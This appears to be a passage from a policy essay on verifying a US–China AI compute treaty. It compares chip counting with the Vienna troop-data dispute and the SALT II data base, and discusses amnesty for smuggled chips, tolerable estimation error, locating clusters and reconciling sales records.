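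Western governments also doubted their own numbers. A CIA document shows the US delegation at a NATO data conference questioning estimates that most of its allies had accepted. In early 1988, the Federation of American Scientists still described the Vienna talks as deadlocked over troop data and verification. That October, British ministers told Parliament that they relied on internal estimates because the Warsaw Pact hadn't published proper data (Hansard, *Warsaw Pact Central Front Forces*).

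When the Warsaw Pact published figures for its forces in Europe in January 1989, some were higher than NATO's estimates. The Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data* reports that the Pact had 59,500 tanks by its own count and 51,500 by NATO's. The counts differed partly because the two sides defined tanks differently, so a gap between a declaration and an outside estimate doesn't prove that anyone lied.

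The data dispute may not have been the only reason the talks failed. Brady writes that nobody involved in preparing the talks expected early, significant cuts. Christoph Bluth, who studied newly opened archives, finds that the East wanted to preserve its military advantages while limiting West German forces.

For chips, the Vienna problem would be most serious under a freeze, because the disputed number would become China's limit. Under a common ceiling, the United States would make the cuts and China would start far below the limit, so a dispute over China's stock would matter less. Chips should also be easier to trace than soldiers, since they come from a few factories and many have serial numbers.

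### The SALT II data base

The United States and the Soviet Union did agree on a starting count in SALT II, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that they signed in June 1979. An attached memorandum, reproduced by FAS (1979), lists the weapons that both sides agreed had existed on November 1, 1978:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile launchers | 1,054 | 1,398 |
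| Submarine missile launchers | 656 | 950 |
| Heavy bombers | 574 | 156 |
| Total | 2,284 | 2,504 |

The treaty set a common ceiling of 2,400 launchers and bombers, falling later to 2,250. On these numbers, the Soviet Union would have had to remove 254 and the United States 34. The Soviet government accepted the count even though it would have to make most of the cuts.

The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979) includes pages of rules on what counts. They exclude 177 partly dismantled American launchers, and they require the Soviet Union to give 31 tanker aircraft visible features showing that they can't serve as bombers. If one launcher of a type has been tested with a multiple-warhead missile, every launcher of that type counts as a multiple-warhead launcher, except test and training launchers. A compute treaty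 could similarly count every chip of a given model at the speed of its fastest version, so that inspectors wouldn't have to test each one.

The Soviet figures may have come from the Americans. In a transcript at the National Security Archive, a participant on the Soviet side recalls that Soviet negotiators never volunteered a number for their own nuclear arms, but waited for the Americans to offer one and then confirmed or adjusted it. This account is hard to reconcile with the signed Soviet declaration of June 1979, unless the declaration mostly confirmed figures the Americans already had. Washington could similarly propose a total for China's chips and ask Beijing to confirm it. But American satellites, which could see missile silos, can't see which chips are in a building.

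Chip counts would also go out of date much faster than weapon counts. Each side declared its weapons again when it signed, seven and a half months after the agreed date. The Soviet total hadn't changed, and the American total had fallen by one bomber. Over the same period, a chip stock that grows 2.5-fold a year would increase by more than three-quarters.

The parties also agreed to update the numbers when the treaty entered into force. According to Law Insider's *Agreed Statement*, they were to maintain the data base at each regular session of their joint commission. But President Carter stopped seeking Senate approval, and the treaty never entered into force. The precedent shows that two rivals can sign the same list, but they never had to keep it up to date under a treaty in force.

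### An amnesty for smuggled chips

Under a freeze, China's government would want smuggled chips counted in its baseline, because at Epoch AI's median estimate they would raise it by almost half. The companies that own the chips would have more to lose by declaring them. Selling restricted chips isn't illegal inside China, but the US government could punish a company that admitted to having them, for instance by cutting it off from American suppliers.

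Declaring a smuggled chip would reveal more under the register in Scher and colleagues' draft, which lists serial numbers where they are available. American investigators could use Nvidia's sales records to trace a declared chip to its first buyer and start looking for the smuggler there. Under a common ceiling, Beijing would have little reason to make the owners come forward, since it too would benefit from their silence.

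An amnesty could make owners more willing to declare their chips. Scher and colleagues' plan for finding chips includes compensation but no amnesty. Governments could buy the chips, or owners could keep using them in monitored facilities, perhaps with subsidized electricity. Compensation alone probably wouldn't persuade a company that feared US sanctions.

If an amnesty covered every chip in China on the day of signature, companies would have a reason to smuggle in more during the talks. Negotiators could instead limit it to chips that arrived before the talks began, but owners might not have reliable records of arrival dates.

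They would also have to decide whether declared smuggled chips raised China's limit. If the limit rose, Washington would be rewarding smuggling with a permanently higher baseline. If it didn't, China would have to switch off one unit of computing power for every smuggled unit it declared, and owners would go back to hiding their chips. A possible compromise is to let declared chips run until they wear out but not allow China to replace them.

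Suppliers outside China who expected prosecution might also press their customers not to declare their chips, and US prosecutors would presumably want to keep pursuing cases like Supermicro's. The treaty body could keep the serial numbers confidential and tell Washington only how many of them matched legal sales. American officials would then learn the size of the smuggled stock but little about who had supplied it.

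### How large an error a treaty could tolerate

The next table expresses Epoch AI's smuggling estimate as a share of a Chinese baseline of 2.02 million H100e, the middle estimate for the end of 2025, and of an American stock of 15 million:

| | Smuggled H100e | Share of China's baseline | Share of the US stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the 90% interval | 290,000 | 14% | 2% |
| Median | 660,000 | 33% | 4% |
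| High end | 1,600,000 | 79% | 11% |
| Width of the interval | 1,310,000 | 65% | 9% |

The number of troops in dispute in Vienna amounted to about 19% of the number the East had declared. As a share of China's baseline, the uncertainty about smuggled chips is more than three times as large.

Under a freeze, any error in the estimate of China's stock would carry over in full to its limit. If the treaty set the limit at 2.02 million H100e and China actually had 2.96 million, China would have to give up or hide 940,000, more than seven times the capacity of the Ulanqab campus. If it actually had 1.65 million, it could add 370,000. Either error would matter a great deal to China, but the American lead would still be at least 5 to 1.

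If the treaty fixed the ratio of American to Chinese computing power, an error in the starting estimate would grow as the American stock grew. Depending on the amount of smuggling, the ratio at the end of 2025 was between about 5 to 1 and 9 to 1. If the American stock later reached 100 million H100e, China could have between 11 million and 20 million under those ratios.

With a common ceiling of 14 million H100e, the same uncertainty would hardly matter at first, because China would be more than 11 million below the limit in every case. It would matter more as China approached the ceiling, because if inspectors had missed 1.3 million H100e, China could exceed its limit by about 9%.

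A treaty that limits training could tolerate much less undeclared computing power. Scher and colleagues calculate that 1,000 H100e could reach their threshold for prohibited training, 10²⁴ FLOP, in about 12 days. A cluster of that size is less than 0.1% of China's baseline, so inspectors could get the national total almost exactly right and still miss it.

### Finding the chips that already exist

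Scher and colleagues devote an appendix to locating existing chips. Each government would find the clusters on its own territory, and foreign inspectors would check that it hadn't missed or concealed any. They would start with the largest:

| Cluster size, H100e | Monitoring in place by | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | Day 1 | About a day or less |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Day 10 | 1 to 12 days |
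| 100 to 1,000 | Day 100 | 12 to 117 days |
| 16 to 100 | Year 2 | 117 days to 2 years |

This timetable conflicts with the draft's own 120-day deadline for registering every cluster above 16 H100e.

On the first day, officials and inspectors would go to the major data centers to stop anyone from removing chips. Satellites and power data would help them find other large sites. The appendix suggests checking all aluminum smelters, which use enough electricity to hide a data center's power use. Inspectors would also interview builders and cooling technicians, who may know about unlisted sites.

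These methods work less well for small clusters. The appendix rates satellite images as very useful for clusters of 10,000 H100e or more but gives them no role for clusters of 100 H100e. Domestic police could instead run sting operations against illegal dealers, and governments could watch the repair trade, where smuggled chips may turn up. Firmware updates could report a chip's location, but an owner with something to hide could refuse to install them. The appendix rates whistleblowers as very useful to foreign inspectors for clusters of every size.

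Scher and colleagues expect most chips to come under monitoring quickly because a few large sites hold most of the capacity. They infer this by fitting a curve to Pilz and colleagues' list of supercomputers, which leaves out small systems. Smuggled chips may be more scattered than the rest. In press reports collected by Epoch AI, one dealer said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. If the buyers kept them in clusters of that size, the deadline for finding them would be day 100.

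Inspectors would also need access to places that a government hasn't declared. In the related draft on the If Anyone Builds It website, a majority of the executive council can order a challenge inspection, and the host country must open the site within 24 hours. Each country is limited to 20 such inspections a year, unless the council changes the limit. If 660,000 smuggled H100e were spread over 660 sites of 1,000 each, inspectors would need 33 years to visit them all at that rate.

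That draft also protects people who report concealed chips or false declarations, and offers asylum to them and their families. If one government disputes another's list, the second government has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The council can then order more monitoring or require that government to hand over hardware.

### Counting from production and sales records

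Governments can use sales records to check the total without finding every building that holds chips. Scher and colleagues propose that governments collect several years of records from chip designers, including Nvidia and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Officials could then compare the buyers with the owners who had declared chips. Foreign inspectors might see only samples of these records, which would protect commercial secrets but make it harder to confirm the total.

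A full account would work by subtraction:

missing chips = chips produced − chips certified destroyed − chips declared in every country

The count would have to be very accurate to settle how many chips were smuggled into China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's computing power. If officials lost track of another 3% in European universities, Gulf data centers and warehouses, the missing computing power would be about twice the amount smuggled into China. Countries outside the treaty would also have to open their records, because the missing chips could otherwise be theirs.

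Moolenaar in 2025 and Phillips-Robins and Tan in 2026 proposed ratio targets that need a similar account of China's stock, but neither proposal would give American officials access to Huawei's books. A treaty could provide that access, and inspectors could then compare Huawei's sales with its supplies of dies and memory. This could resolve disagreements such as the one over how many chips Huawei made in 2025.

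New chips would be easier to count than old ones. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, monitoring would begin at the factories that make processors and memory and continue until the finished chips were installed. Any plant that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Owners would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and inspectors could watch the transfer.

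Scher and colleagues argue that governments would still have to find old chips even if these soon became a small part of a growing stock, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Under a freeze on computing power, the share would stay high too, since new chips could only replace old ones.
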